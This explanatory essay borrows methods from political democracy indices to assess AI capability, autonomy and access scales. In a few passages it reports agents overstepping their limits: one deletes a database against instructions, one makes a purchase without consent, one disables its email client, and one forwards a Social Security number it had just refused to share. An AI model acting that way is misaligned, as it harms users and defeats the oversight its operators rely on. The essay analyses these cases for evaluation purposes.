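# What political indices can teach evaluators about grading the power and affordances of AI systems

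## What does it mean to give an AI system a level, and why look at democracy indices?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested those safeguards.

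AI developers and outside evaluators now assign systems many kinds of levels. Some describe how dangerous a model's abilities are, others how much it does unsupervised or what it has access to. Each level summarizes a lot of evidence in one word, and people then act on that word. Political scientists have similarly rated how democratic countries are since the 1950s, and they have argued for decades over what the ratings mean, who should assign them and how to combine their parts. Those disputes produced methods that AI evaluators can borrow, with some care.

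### What an ordinal scale allows

Levels like "High" and "Critical" belong to an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no known distance between them. *Conceptualization and Measurement*, a handbook chapter on method by Munck, Møller and Skaaning, lists it among four standard kinds of scale. A nominal scale only names groups, such as monarchies and republics. An interval scale has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as kilograms do. Only a ratio scale supports statements like "twice as heavy", so it makes no sense to call something "twice as Critical".

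Because the distances between levels are undefined, averaging levels can give arbitrary results. Microsoft's safety framework, for example, rates a model's capability in each risk area as low, medium, high or critical. Suppose an evaluator numbers these levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Model A is rated low on cyberattacks and high on weapons, while model B is rated medium on both, so each averages 2. But any increasing set of numbers would preserve the order of the levels. With 1, 2, 5 and 20, A averages 3 and B averages 2. With 1, 4, 5 and 6, A averages 3 and B averages 4. The evaluator's choice of numbers can therefore make either model appear more dangerous, even though their ratings haven't changed.

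An ordinal scale permits any relabelling *f* for which *f*(x) > *f*(y) whenever x > y, and a claim about the scale is meaningful only if it stays true under every such *f*. "A is above B on weapons" passes this test, and so does a count of how many models are at high or above. Averages, differences and ratios fail, as does the claim that a developer's models "rose two levels this year and one last year, so progress doubled". The example also relies on the assumption that "high" for cyberattacks is as bad as "high" for weapons, which the order within each scale does not support.

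Still, Munck and colleagues point out that ordinal scales sometimes fit a concept better than finer scales do. The right to vote, for instance, spread one social group at a time, and a scale with steps captures that well. Some properties of AI systems plausibly move in steps too, such as whether a person approves every action, only the risky ones, or none. Skill at finding software flaws looks more continuous, so an evaluator who divides it into levels is imposing the steps.

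### Safety frameworks, and five words to keep apart

Most of the levels with consequences are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development. Anthropic's original policy went further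 by promising that the company would pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Lawmakers have adopted the idea of assigning levels to AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

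It is often harder to say exactly what a level rates, because ordinary talk about "powerful" AI mixes several properties. Suppose a small shop hires a bookkeeper. Her *capability* is what she can do, such as run a payroll or move money between accounts, given suitable tools and a serious attempt to draw the ability out. Her *affordances* are the tools, connections and resources she has in this shop, including a bank login that would let her send any sum anywhere. Her *permissions* are what the owner has authorised, such as paying invoices of up to £500. Her *autonomy* is how far she acts without someone directing or approving her steps; the owner might countersign each payment or just glance at the statement once a month. Her *power* is what she could bring about given all of these together.

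These can easily change independently. If the owner cancels the login, the bookkeeper's capability doesn't change, but she loses most of her power over the shop's money. If the owner raises the limit to £5,000, only the bookkeeper's permissions change. Since the login works for any sum, the limit protects the shop only as long as she respects it. An evaluator who rates an AI system by its permissions alone is likewise assuming that the system, and whoever is using it, will respect them.

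OpenAI describes Astra's level as what the model can do "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". This description of capability explicitly assumes certain affordances and a good deal of autonomy. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds, however, that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they concern a model's raw capability or its capability combined with its surroundings, including whether the attacker using it is a novice or an expert. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model against the same threshold and reach different levels without either making a mistake.

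### Four ways to rate a country

Democracy indices have this trouble too, and four of them will come up repeatedly.

Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, has published its survey *Freedom in the World* every year since 1978. Its researchers rate each country on political rights and on civil liberties, and the organisation then labels the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Why Choice Matters* (Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg, 2018), a history of the field, notes that the survey's makers never intended it to meet scientific standards, but scholars still used it in many studies.

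Polity is an academic dataset whose first version dates from 1975. Researchers code patterns of political authority in each country and combine them into a 21-point scale from −10, full autocracy, to +10, full democracy. Measuring democracy was not this project's main purpose either, though it became the popular use. *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy* (Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius, 2015) classes the scale as ordinal, along with Freedom House's two ratings, so a move from −7 to −6 need not be as large as a move from 5 to 6.

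The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business in the same group as *The Economist*, started its Democracy Index in 2006. Møller and Skaaning (2021) examine its construction in *Varieties of Measurement*. The index has 60 indicators (specific questions that feed into a broader score) in five categories: elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, participation and political culture. The answers come from expert judgement for 42 questions, opinion surveys for 14 and public statistics for 4, and each question allows only two or three possible answers. One expert rates each country, and the company's own team then adjusts the results across regions and the world. This produces five category scores and an overall score. The company publishes neither the answers to individual questions nor the names of its experts, so an outsider cannot find out why a country got its score.

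Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is based at the University of Gothenburg and is by far the largest of the four, with about 3,500 country experts in 2021. Several experts answer the same question about the same country and year, and a statistical model combines their answers. V-Dem also distinguishes electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian and majoritarian conceptions of democracy. It therefore provides many separate indicators and several indices, and users have to choose the one that fits their question.

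These design differences can matter a great deal. The Washington Post's *How do you measure democracy* plots Russia's scores from Polity and Freedom House on one graph, and by the turn of the century the two lines are far apart, with Freedom House rating Russia as much less democratic. The indices also disagree about the world as a whole. By 2018 Freedom House was reporting twelve straight years of decline and spoke of a crisis of democracy. Giebler and colleagues contrast this with a comparison of four indices that found little evidence of a global retreat between 2000 and 2013, and with a study using V-Dem data that found a moderate one.

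### Three tasks that every index has to get right

In 2002 the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen split the work of building an index into three tasks, which gave the field a way to identify where an index goes wrong. *Conceptualisation* is deciding which attributes belong to the concept and how they relate, without including too many or too few, or counting the same thing twice. *Measurement* is choosing indicators and scales that capture those attributes, preferably several indicators that other people can check against other sources. *Aggregation* is combining many scores into one, using a rule that matches the theory. If a country without real elections is not a democracy whatever its other merits, then adding up points is the wrong rule.

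Careful measurement cannot fix a badly defined concept. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index counts active citizens and a democratic political culture as parts of democracy. Møller and Skaaning object that these may help democracy last but are not parts of it. If they are right, better surveys of political culture would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. Researchers also can't use the index to test whether political culture supports democracy, because the index already includes political culture. AI levels can have the same problem. If an evaluator lowers a model's danger rating because the developer has good safeguards, nobody can use that rating to decide which safeguards the model needs.

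Munck and Verkuilen concluded that "no single index offers a satisfactory response to all three challenges". Their review covered Freedom House and Polity but predated the Democracy Index and V-Dem. Giebler and colleagues think the field has since acted on much of the criticism, and that the harder task for users today is understanding how the good indices differ.

### From an idea to a score

A second tool helps locate disagreements more precisely. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels, running from an idea down to a number. The *background concept* is all the meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy". The *systematised concept* is the specific version that a researcher adopts and defines. The *indicators*, by which they mean any systematic scoring procedure, produce the *scores* for individual cases. Researchers work down the levels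 and also back up, since odd scores may lead them to repair an indicator or rethink the definition.

Adcock and Collier illustrate this with Mexico before 2000, the year the long-ruling party lost the presidency. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 and a critic calls that absurd. The critic may mean that the indicators do a bad job of capturing the index's own definition of democracy, which is a complaint about measurement. Or the critic may reject the definition, perhaps because it leaves out economic equality. Evidence about Mexican elections can't settle that second complaint, and Adcock and Collier want researchers to argue it separately, because a measure is valid or invalid only relative to a particular systematised concept.

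Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the four levels to generative AI. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every possible group and every idea of what counts as demeaning. To systematise it, an evaluator picks particular groups, adopts a definition and finds linguistic patterns that express it, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in an output, and these counts are added together. The evaluator then chooses who will do the counting (linguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers) and writes their instructions. The paper makes one change to the scheme. Adcock and Collier use "indicator" for both the quantity and the procedure that measures it, whereas Wallach and colleagues put the quantity in the systematised concept and treat the procedure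 as a separate instrument.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping gave crowdworkers only a loose definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether, say, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Tests of mathematical reasoning start from different, mostly unstated ideas of what mathematical reasoning is. Wallach and colleagues propose borrowing the process of measurement from the social sciences, but warn against borrowing the instruments themselves, such as competency tests designed for people.

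"Autonomy" can be taken through the same four steps. The background concept is a mix of meanings, as people use the word for working unsupervised, finishing long jobs, choosing one's own goals and sometimes resisting correction. An evaluator who cares about how much human checking remains might systematise it as how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The evaluator would still have to decide whether approving a whole plan counts as approving each step in it. Under this definition, the rating has to apply to the model as a particular office has set it up, because the same model may wait for approval in one firm and go ahead without it in another.

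The evaluator could take three indicators from the logs: the share of actions the system took without prior approval, the median number of actions between human interventions, and whether a person must approve any irreversible action. For example, over 200 sessions, a coding assistant might take 90 per cent of its actions without prior approval and a median of 40 actions between interventions, but need a person's approval before deleting data. A rule then converts these findings into a score, such as level 3 of 5.

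Now suppose three colleagues object to the 3. All of them would probably say "the autonomy score is wrong", but for different reasons. The first thinks it is too low because the assistant can finish a day's work alone, which assumes a different systematised concept, one closer to capability. The second has noticed that the logs leave out commands the assistant ran in the background, which is a fixable fault in the indicators. The third thinks that a required signature should keep any system at level 2 or below, which is an argument about aggregation.

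### How far the comparison goes

Little published work applies the methods of democracy indices to levels of AI autonomy. Wallach and colleagues come close, but they write about evaluation in general, not about ordered levels that trigger safeguards. Many of the lessons from political science for AI levels are therefore inferences that nobody has yet tried on these scales.

AI systems also differ from countries in how they can be rated. An evaluator can put one model through the same task a hundred times, then change its tools and run it again, but nobody can rerun a country's history, such as Russia's in the 1990s. Evaluators have far fewer cases to compare, though. The Economist Intelligence Unit can rate some 165 countries year after year, while frontier AI systems are few and soon replaced. Their makers also hold much of the evidence, from training records to internal test results, and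 often assign the level themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra. Governments hide things from raters too, but none of the four indices lets a government rate itself.

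## What do today's scales of AI autonomy, access and power measure?

Researchers have published at least eight scales of AI autonomy, most with five or six levels, and the same system can be at level 1 on one scale and level 4 on another. Much of this disagreement arises because the scales use the word "autonomy" differently. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers evaluate AI agents, which are systems that take actions towards a goal instead of only producing text. They found that some scales grade autonomy by the tasks an agent performs, some by the role the agent plays for its user, and some by the role that remains for the user.

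*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) had already drawn a broader distinction between definitions of autonomy that concern the absence of human oversight and those that concern the ability to act in complex environments and adapt to them. It therefore defines separate levels for supervision and capability. These can differ widely for the same system, as with a thermostat, which runs for years without supervision but can do almost nothing.

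### Four scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) names each level after the AI's role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades a system by how much of the work it can do without the person in charge. The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) runs from machines that follow a fixed program to ones that need no human oversight. The last two papers adapted their levels from those for self-driving cars.

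| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system can perform | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Mirsky: the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | only what the person in charge dictates | – | follows a fixed program |
| 1 | an operator | a single task | a tool | supports a human's actions |
| 2 | a collaborator | a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | a consultant | acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks |
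| 3 | a consultant | most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | a collaborator | acts alone in some conditions and can hand control back |
| 4 | an approver | all tasks in certain circumstances | an expert | acts alone all the time, but a human can override it |
| 5 | an observer | all tasks without oversight | an agent | acts alone in all conditions |

"Collaborator" and "consultant" appear in two of the columns, in opposite orders. Morris and colleagues put "consultant" at level 2 and use it for an AI that waits for a human to call on it. Feng and colleagues put it at level 3 and use it for a human whom the AI calls on.

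Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one agent, which has the same model, tools and computer at every level and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At level 2, the user and agent agree on a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4, the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance when a website requires a password. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or switch the agent off.

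Since the model and tools stay the same in all five versions, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy.

The proposed test partly undoes this separation, though. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user present. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a user starts giving approvals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. If two agents have the same design but one has a better model, that one may succeed alone and receive level 5, while the other needs advice and receives level 3. Their levels would then differ because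 of capability.

Morris and colleagues deliberately linked autonomy to capability. On their separate performance scale, "competent" meant at least matching the median skilled adult and "expert" meant reaching the 90th percentile. Lassiter and Bent summarise them as suggesting that systems would reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progressed. This is a sensible forecast, because few people want to leave an unreliable system alone with important work. But capability is a poor measure of a particular system's autonomy, since the owner of a very capable system may still insist on approving everything it does.

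Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording allows both readings. Their levels describe what a system "can" perform, and "can" may refer to its ability or to its current arrangements. Suppose a model could handle every task in an accounts department, but the manager checks each step. One rater might put it at level 4 or 5 because of what it could do, and another at level 2 because the manager has to stay engaged.

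Some scales require ability even when they are meant to measure something else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades research systems from 0 to 5 and states that the levels describe human intervention and do not by themselves measure intelligence. But a level 5 system must be able to identify important scientific problems and create new concepts and methods. A mediocre system would therefore miss level 5 even if a laboratory left it entirely unsupervised.

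Mirsky's scale also mixes judgement with freedom. At level 3 a system must decide for itself when to hand control back, as a surgical robot might when a wound bleeds unexpectedly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them. One agent disabled its email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues placed the agents' understanding at level 2, because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, but placed their actions, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, at level 4. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the split is unlikely to come from a misreading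 of the scale.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses a scale on which the level rises as users give less input and as developers write less of the code. These two changes need not happen together. For example, a fixed script that runs unattended for a month needs no user input, but its developers wrote every step.

The shortest measure of oversight, and perhaps the cleanest, comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It has four levels of "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. At the first level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second it acts after a human approves, at the third it acts unless a human stops it, and at the fourth it acts with no human involvement. A rater can apply these levels without knowing how clever the system is, but they don't measure how much damage an action could do.

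### Separating ability from authority

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a framework for AI systems at ExxonMobil, where they work. It distinguishes what a system can do from what it is permitted to do, just as a capable bookkeeper may still need her employer's signature for each payment. Each system gets two ratings from 1 to 5.

The capability rating describes what the system could do. At level 1 it returns a result when called, like a pattern-recognition model. At level 2 it can reason well enough to advise. A level 3 system can plan and use tools to complete a task a human has defined, as a junior operator would. At level 4 it can work out the steps towards a goal by itself, and at level 5 it could run an entire operation, like a plant manager.

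The allowed-autonomy rating describes what the company lets the system do, and each level is named for the human's part. At level 1, "hands on", a person calls the agent for each small task. At level 2, "instructions on", the agent only gives advice. At level 3, "eyes on", it acts under supervision, and the company must limit harm by requiring approval, keeping actions reversible or some other means. At level 4, "mind on", people set the goals and limits but do not watch the steps. At level 5, "mind off", they set only the policy.

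Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which caps its allowed autonomy, so a system with capability 3 can have allowed autonomy of at most 3. They then assess the risk and choose a lower level if the risk is too high. If even level 1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its agents has capability level 3, but the whole system has level 4 because together the agents can pursue the goal "find and fix data gaps". The company allows it autonomy level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system advises oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It has capability level 3 and allowed autonomy level 2, because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

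Keeping two ratings lets the company tighten or loosen a system's permissions without reassessing its capability. Access has no separate scale. It is covered partly by the capability rating, where level 3 requires the use of tools, and partly by the risk review. If the company connected the data-repair system to the controls of a refinery, its capability rating might not change, and the framework would reflect the new danger only if somebody repeated the risk review.

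Access is much more central in the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The playbook largely sets capability aside, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to people losing control of an AI system, or at what level. It looks instead at a system's deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), affordances and permissions. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is in a much safer context than one that helps the same army choose targets.

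Stix and colleagues describe one system that can open a social media site but has no permission to publish, and another that has permission but can't reach the site. They offer a set of checks rather than levels. For each affordance, the people deploying the system should consider whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials, for example, could give itself more computing resources or wider privileges.

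Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade something close to access. Their "efficacy" scale combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one the system can affect only through people. They also grade autonomy, goal complexity and generality, and report the four scores separately as a profile. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy and Claude gets a 3. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 on both scales. Someone who saw only the autonomy scores would think a Go program needs as much oversight as an agent that can operate a computer.

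The three kinds of environment don't cover every agent. One that sends bank transfers, for example, works neither in a simulation nor with physical objects, and it may move the money without going through a person.

Most of these schemes rely on someone's description of the system. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the code instead, which is cheaper and safer than running an agent to see what it does. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of these concern impact:

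- **Actions:** the system can only converse, can use specific tools, or can run any code.
- **Environment:** the system has restricted access, runs in a container that protects the host machine, or has access to both the internet and the machine.

The other three concern oversight:

- **Orchestration:** the developer has fixed how the agents interact, has set a limit on their interactions, or has set none.
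- **Human in the loop:** the agents always consult the user, consult the user only about when to stop, or never do.
- **Observability:** the user gets a dashboard or explanations, gets only logs, or gets nothing.

Real applications can rank differently on impact and oversight. GPT-Academic can run arbitrary code in an unconstrained environment but always consults its user, while AutoTx has only preset tools in a protected environment but never consults its user. Which one counts as more autonomous depends on which attributes one cares about. The scores also don't measure the strength of the underlying model, so a developer could replace a weak language model with a far stronger one without changing the application's ratings.

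### How the scales order three invented systems

Suppose an evaluator scores every system from 0 to 4 on capability, on access (its affordances) and on independence from approval (its autonomy). Three invented systems show how much the choice of scale matters:

- **System A (4, 1, 1)** is a top model on a sealed computer, where it can edit one folder and a person approves nearly every edit.
- **System B (2, 3, 3)** is a middling model that answers a shop's email and issues refunds all day, passing only unusual cases to staff.
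- **System C (4, 4, 1)** is the same model as in A, now with administrator access to a company's servers, where an engineer approves nearly every change.

A rater following the published descriptions might place them like this:

| Scale | System A | System B | System C | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | 1 | 4 | 1 | B, then A and C together |
| Mirsky, autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 | B, then A and C together |
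| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 2 | 3 | 2 | B, then A and C together |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | 3 | 4 | 3 | B, then A and C together |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | 5 | 3 | 5 | A and C together, then B |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | 1 | 3 | 4 | C, B, A |
| Cihon and colleagues, impact | lowest | middle | highest | C, B, A |

Each system comes first or joint first on at least one scale, and last or joint last on another. Some of these placements could move by a level, but the broad pattern would remain. On Morris and colleagues' scale, B is highest if the rater looks at the role the AI plays, because B drives the interaction, but A and C are highest if the rater assumes that autonomy follows capability.

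A and C get the same rating on the autonomy scales because a person approves the work in both cases. They also get the same rating on the capability scale because they contain the same model. Yet a security team would want a rating to distinguish access to one folder from access to all of a company's servers.

Under Zheng and colleagues' framework, B's capability of 3 means its autonomy should be at most 3, but it works at level 4. A reviewer would tell the shop to supervise it more closely. The other autonomy scales give B a high level but don't indicate that this might be more freedom than the model can handle.

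Feng and colleagues' test could reverse their row of the table. C would fail the first round, because it can do very little until the engineer approves. In the next round the user starts giving approvals, which is all C needs to succeed, so it could receive level 4. B has a weaker model and might also need advice, which would put it at level 3. An evaluator could avoid this reversal by also recording how often the agent needed approval.

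None of these rows is a rating of power, which depends on all three scores together, and combining them raises problems of its own.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

C's low score for independence assumes that the engineer's approval really controls what happens. Political scientists have a similar problem with constitutions, and they distinguish what the rules say (*de jure*) from what is true in practice (*de facto*). *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) points out that universal voting rights matter little for electoral democracy if elections are fraudulent or opposition candidates cannot run.

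The additive part of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index gives more weight to components that depend on how a state behaves in practice. Suffrage and elected officials, on which a country can score well largely through its formal institutions, have a weight of one eighth each. Clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression depend more on whether the state respects people's rights in practice, and have a weight of one quarter each. A country that restricts the vote can still lose a lot of its score through another part of the formula.

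An AI system's rules on paper are its permissions, which may be in a company policy, a contract or an instruction to the model. What it can do in practice depends on its tools, its credentials and the technical barriers around it. The two are easy to confuse. Stix and colleagues, for example, define permissions as authorisations but then describe them as whether the developers have enabled the system to use its capabilities. If nothing in the setup enforces a rule, it works only if the agent follows it, as with the bookkeeper's £500 limit.

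Agents do not always follow such rules. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can use websites, to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent first.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had nominal owners, identified only by text in the agents' instructions, which the agents could not verify. In practice, the agents ran file commands for almost anyone who asked, unless the request looked obviously harmful. One agent refused to give out a Social Security number and then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it.

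Agents can also act less independently than their settings allow. Shapira and colleagues' agents had the tools to schedule their own work and continue a task unprompted, but they rarely did so and kept asking people for detailed instructions. Even an agent that had been told to act autonomously did this. Software faults may explain part of this behavior, but a rater who looked only at the agents' settings would have overestimated how independently they worked.

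Required approval may involve little human oversight. AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent seek a person's input after every step, but Cihon and colleagues note that if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay without hearing from anybody. An agent can also consult its user while running many other agents that never do. A person who does respond may not be paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry about users who give "meaningless" approvals, and argue that an agent that can earn money alone poses much the same risk as one that needs a single easy approval first. If C's engineer approves 300 changes a day without reading them, C's independence in practice is closer to 3 than to 1.

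V-Dem's measures of practice mostly concern what happened, such as whether an election was clean, but an evaluator of AI systems also needs to know what could happen. A system may stay within an unenforced limit for a thousand sessions and break it in the next, perhaps because an attacker has found a prompt that makes it do so. It therefore makes sense to record separately what the owner has authorised, what the setup makes possible, and what the system has done. When the rating is used to choose safeguards, it should usually be based on what the setup makes possible. The record of what the owner authorised is still useful for working out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

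Evaluators can test what is possible by copying C's setup, replacing the company's servers with dummies, and checking whether a change goes through without the engineer's approval. If it does, C can change anything on the servers by itself, regardless of its permissions. The same fault in A would put only one folder at risk.

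## Does a level mean the same thing for different systems and in different years?

Even on a single scale, a car at level 3 and a coding agent at level 3 may have little in common except the number, and a company may mean something different by "level 3" in 2026 than it did in 2023. Political scientists met the first problem when they applied concepts made for Western states to the rest of the world, and the second when they compared human rights scores from different decades.

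### Stretched concepts and diminished subtypes

The world had about 80 states in 1946 and was approaching 150 by 1970. Scholars who wanted to compare all of them had a vocabulary drawn from Western politics, and many made it fit by using the words more vaguely. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called this "conceptual stretching".

Every concept has an *extension*, the set of things it applies to, and an *intension*, the list of features a thing needs to be in that set. Adding features to the list shrinks the set. "Civil service", for example, implies a modern state, so the term doesn't fit a society without one. "Administration" requires less and fits more societies, and "staff" fits nearly all of them. Sartori calls moving to a broader term climbing a ladder of abstraction. He doesn't object to it, because a scholar who writes "staff" has openly given up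 the claim about a modern state. But a scholar who wrote about the "civil service" of a chief's household would be stretching the concept, which means widening the set without shortening the list. Readers would then assume things about that household that aren't true.

One check is to ask what a concept excludes. Some theorists had explained politics through "groups" without saying what would not count as a group, so no researcher could find a case that didn't fit. Sartori also rejected the reply that such distinctions are all a matter of degree. Two things must both have an attribute before one can have more of it than the other, so a numerical scale still needs a definition of what it measures.

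Climbing the ladder loses detail, though. Britain, the United States and Guatemala in the mid-1990s were all "electoral regimes", but that label leaves out what most people would want to know about Guatemala. Collier and Levitsky (1997), in *Democracy with Adjectives*, found that scholars had coined hundreds of subtypes of democracy for such cases. Some of these, like "parliamentary democracy", are full democracies of a particular kind. An "illiberal democracy", however, has elections but lacks proper civil liberties, so by most definitions it isn't fully a democracy. Collier and Levitsky call this a *diminished subtype*. The label identifies the missing feature and implies that the others are present, which gives some detail without stretching the concept. It also applies to different countries than "democracy" does. Of the three above, Guatemala is the only illiberal democracy, and probably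 the only one that doesn't count as a democracy.

An obvious objection is that a country that isn't a democracy shouldn't be called a kind of democracy. Collier and Levitsky acknowledge this and suggest calling these cases "blends". They also mention Bruce Bagley, who rejected six such labels for the Colombian regime of 1958 to 1974, including "restricted" and "oligarchical" democracy, and called it an "inclusionary authoritarian regime" instead. Many scholars later made a similar choice and wrote about "competitive authoritarianism", in which the opposition seriously contests elections but the government abuses the state to tilt them. This can lead to the opposite error of labeling democracies authoritarian. Cameron (2018) argues in *Making Sense of Competitive Authoritarianism* that Bolivia under Evo Morales and Ecuador under Rafael Correa were flawed democracies that the concept misclassified.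 Scholars also kept adding adjectives to both "democracy" and "authoritarianism", and Bogaards (2009) complained that the new typologies had unclear boundaries and seemingly arbitrary coding.

Scholars can also change the definition of democracy. In Chile, El Salvador and Paraguay, the armed forces kept control of some areas of policy even after relatively free elections. Some scholars therefore required that elected governments have effective power to govern, and stopped counting these countries as democracies. This made explicit what studies of rich democracies had taken for granted. But a new definition changes the meaning of every subtype built on the old one, and Collier and Levitsky warn against "definitional gerrymandering", in which a scholar writes a new definition for each awkward case.

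### From cars to teams of agents

The best-known levels of autonomy are for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six of them in its standard J3016. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver monitors the road. At level 3 the system also monitors the road, under conditions the manufacturer specifies, but a person must take over when alerted. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, and a level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could.

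These levels depend on some convenient features of driving. A person and a system divide a single task between them. It is clear who has to act when the system can't continue, which engineers call the fallback. The manufacturer can state the operating conditions, such as motorways in dry weather. Mirsky's scale and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's both adapted the car levels to AI in general, where not all of these features are present.

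| Feature | Car | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known task | driving | no, it does whatever the user asks | usually, though the agent may reinterpret it | a shared goal that the agents split up as they go |
| Division of work between person and system | yes | yes, but the person takes nearly all the actions | yes | partly, since agents also divide work among themselves |
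| Fallback | the driver takes over or the car stops safely | the user ignores the answer | a developer takes over or the agent stops | unclear, since stopping one agent leaves the others running |
| Stated operating conditions | roads, speeds and weather | rarely | possible, such as one code repository | difficult, since agents create new situations for each other |

A chat assistant that only writes text has almost no control to hand back to its user. Calling it level 1 tells readers that a person does most of the work, but the rest of what level 1 means for a car does not apply.

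Coding agents keep more of the features, but the step from level 3 to level 4 no longer works. This step matters in a car because at level 3 a distracted person may have only seconds to take control at high speed. A coding agent that gets stuck on Friday can usually wait until Monday. Since stopping is normally safe, an agent that stops whenever it has a problem would meet the fallback requirement for level 4, even if that happened every ten minutes.

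When agents work as a team, it isn't clear whether to rate each agent or the whole team. ExxonMobil's data-repair system received a higher capability level than any of the agents in it, and the same could happen with autonomy levels. Suppose a manager agent approves everything that ten other agents do. Each of the ten needs approval to act, but no human reviews any of their actions. A rater who counts the manager's approval as oversight has stretched the concept in the way Sartori describes.

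An evaluator could ask a broader question, which is only how much of the work goes ahead without a person directing or approving it. This question makes sense for all four kinds of system, but it ignores fallback and operating conditions. It therefore seems best to use the broad question to compare different kinds of system, and a more detailed scale within each kind. A car's level 3 and a coding agent's level 3 would then belong to different scales, so evaluators should not put them in the same column of a table.

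### Agents that need approval

The definition of the root concept, "agent", determines whether an "agent with approval" is a diminished subtype, like an illiberal democracy, or a different thing altogether. If an agent is any system that takes actions towards a goal, then needing approval doesn't remove any defining feature, and an agent with approval is fully an agent, just as a parliamentary democracy is fully a democracy.

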